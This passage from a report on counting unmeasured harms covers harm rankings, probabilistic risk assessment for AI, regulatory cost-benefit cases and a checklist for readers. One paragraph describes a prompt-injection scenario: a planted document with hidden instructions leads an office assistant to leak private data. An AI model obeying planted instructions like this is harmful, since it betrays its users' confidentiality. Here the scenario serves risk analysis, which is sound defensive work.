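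Political and economic harm came first because it mostly affected the groups at the top of the order. Vei and colleagues say they chose that order "for illustrative purposes only", but it largely determines the ranking. Because the scores reflect who suffered rather than how badly, an artist's death would count for less than a minor nuisance to the general public. Like the average severity in the Delphi study, the score also treats every step in the order as equal, which an ordinal method is supposed to avoid.

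Vei and colleagues consider the ranking robust. When they swapped up to five randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring groups, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.98 or higher, where 1 means the rankings are identical. But swapping neighbours represents only mild disagreement about which groups matter most. Someone who thinks harm to vulnerable groups matters most and harm to governments matters least could get a very different result, as the wide ranges in the table suggest.

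The top and bottom of the ranking also stayed the same when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of the annotations. This shows that the sample was large enough, but not that it was complete. The data they received did not include the environment as an affected group, and randomly deleting annotations cannot reveal a missing group.

The framework can also use severity ratings for the incidents themselves, which would be a better basis. Even then, the state could use an ordinal ranking to judge that wrongful rejection is worse than late software, but not to decide whether preventing it is worth $40 million.

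### Tracing the pathways to harm

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks a possible disaster into steps and estimates the chance of each. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale example in 1975. Engineers work backwards from an accident, such as damage to a reactor's core, to the failures that could cause it. They also work forwards from a failure, such as a power cut, through the safety systems that might keep it from causing an accident.

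*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies both directions to AI. Assessors go through a list of what a system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item at the highest level it could plausibly reach, with everything else unchanged, and look for new ways it could cause harm. They must consider harm from success as well as from failure. Because they start from the system instead of past incidents, they can find harms that have never happened.

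For example, an office assistant may be able to add outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves it while answering a routine question, follows the instructions, and sends private data to the attacker.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone tries this in a given year, a 10% chance that the document gets in if they try, and a 50% chance that the assistant obeys the document if it gets in. The chance of a leak that year is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%. These numbers are invented, and Wisakanto and colleagues would ask only for a broad band. Their scales have six levels of severity and nine of likelihood, and the lowest likelihood level is less than one in a trillion. Assessors must also record their evidence and assumptions, and how much the estimate would change if an important assumption proved wrong.

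The method can include slow harms. In another example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a medical program makes slightly biased diagnoses. The errors add up as more hospitals start using similar programs and doctors adjust their work to them, until one group of patients gets worse care everywhere.

The summary can still hide such harms. The report card shows only the highest risk level found for each part of the system, so ten moderate risks can look no worse than one. Readers also need the separate table that counts the scenarios at every level.

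Using the highest level can also distort comparisons between systems. The more scenarios a team examines, the more likely it is to find an alarming one, so a carefully studied system may look more dangerous than one that was studied less. Assessors should put similar effort into each system.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are subjective and hard to check for rare events, and that a thorough assessment takes a lot of time and expertise. They also accept that their method can't fully deal with dangers nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when analysts can't list everything that might happen.

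Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. They call Wisakanto's version of PRA "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is a co-author of their paper. Their agenda covers cyberattacks, weapons and some forms of loss of control, but leaves out job losses and biased algorithms.

### Whether these methods change decisions

There is little evidence that methods for including unmeasured harms change decisions. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* describes a 2015 food-safety rule as a successful use of break-even analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration couldn't predict how many outbreaks of food poisoning the rule would prevent, so it calculated how many the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. This made the agency's reasoning clearer, but the example doesn't show that the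 agency would have decided differently without the calculation.

In Masur and Posner's data, counted benefits exceeded counted costs in 44 of the 48 rules for which agencies had partial figures for both. This could be because agencies drop rules when the numbers look bad, or because they publish numbers mainly when the numbers help their case.

Sometimes the figures can't affect the decision. A 2013 rule required airline co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying time. It cost $312.7 million and had $23 million in benefits, but the Department of Transportation adopted it because Congress had ordered it to. Masur and Posner roughly estimated that the mercury rule would prevent $48.9 million worth of heart attacks. Including that figure would still have left the benefits of reducing mercury far below the $9.6 billion cost.

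Courts can press agencies to produce estimates. The Securities and Exchange Commission once argued that it had no reliable way to estimate the cost of a rule on mutual funds. A federal appeals court rejected this argument and told the agency to "hazard a guess" about which estimate was correct. That duty came from a particular law, though, and the missing number was a cost to industry rather than a harm to the public.

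For AI, the evidence is even weaker. Vei and colleagues suggest that the European Union could use their ranking to set priorities, but they don't report that any government has done so. The PRA workbook was an early test version in 2025, and Wisakanto and colleagues had feedback from expert reviewers but no record of a changed decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modelling for advanced AI "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one provider 4% for risk modelling, partly because its documents didn't trace step by step how harm could occur.

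People can at least find out later that a numerical prediction was wrong, which is much harder with a warning that damage could be "significant". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses barely change, the assessors know they need to review the model.

### A checklist for readers

Someone reading another person's comparison can ask:

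- Does it include every realistic option, including doing nothing?
- Is there a list of the harms left out, with a reason for each?
- Did the assessor look for each harm in every option, over the same period and for the same service?
- Does any blank or "not quantified" entry count as zero in the total?
- How large would all the omitted harms together have to be to reverse the result, and is that plausible?
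- Does the ranking stay the same at both ends of the uncertain estimates?
- Who would suffer the omitted harms, and how many people is that?
- Would someone who read only the summary know that these harms exist?
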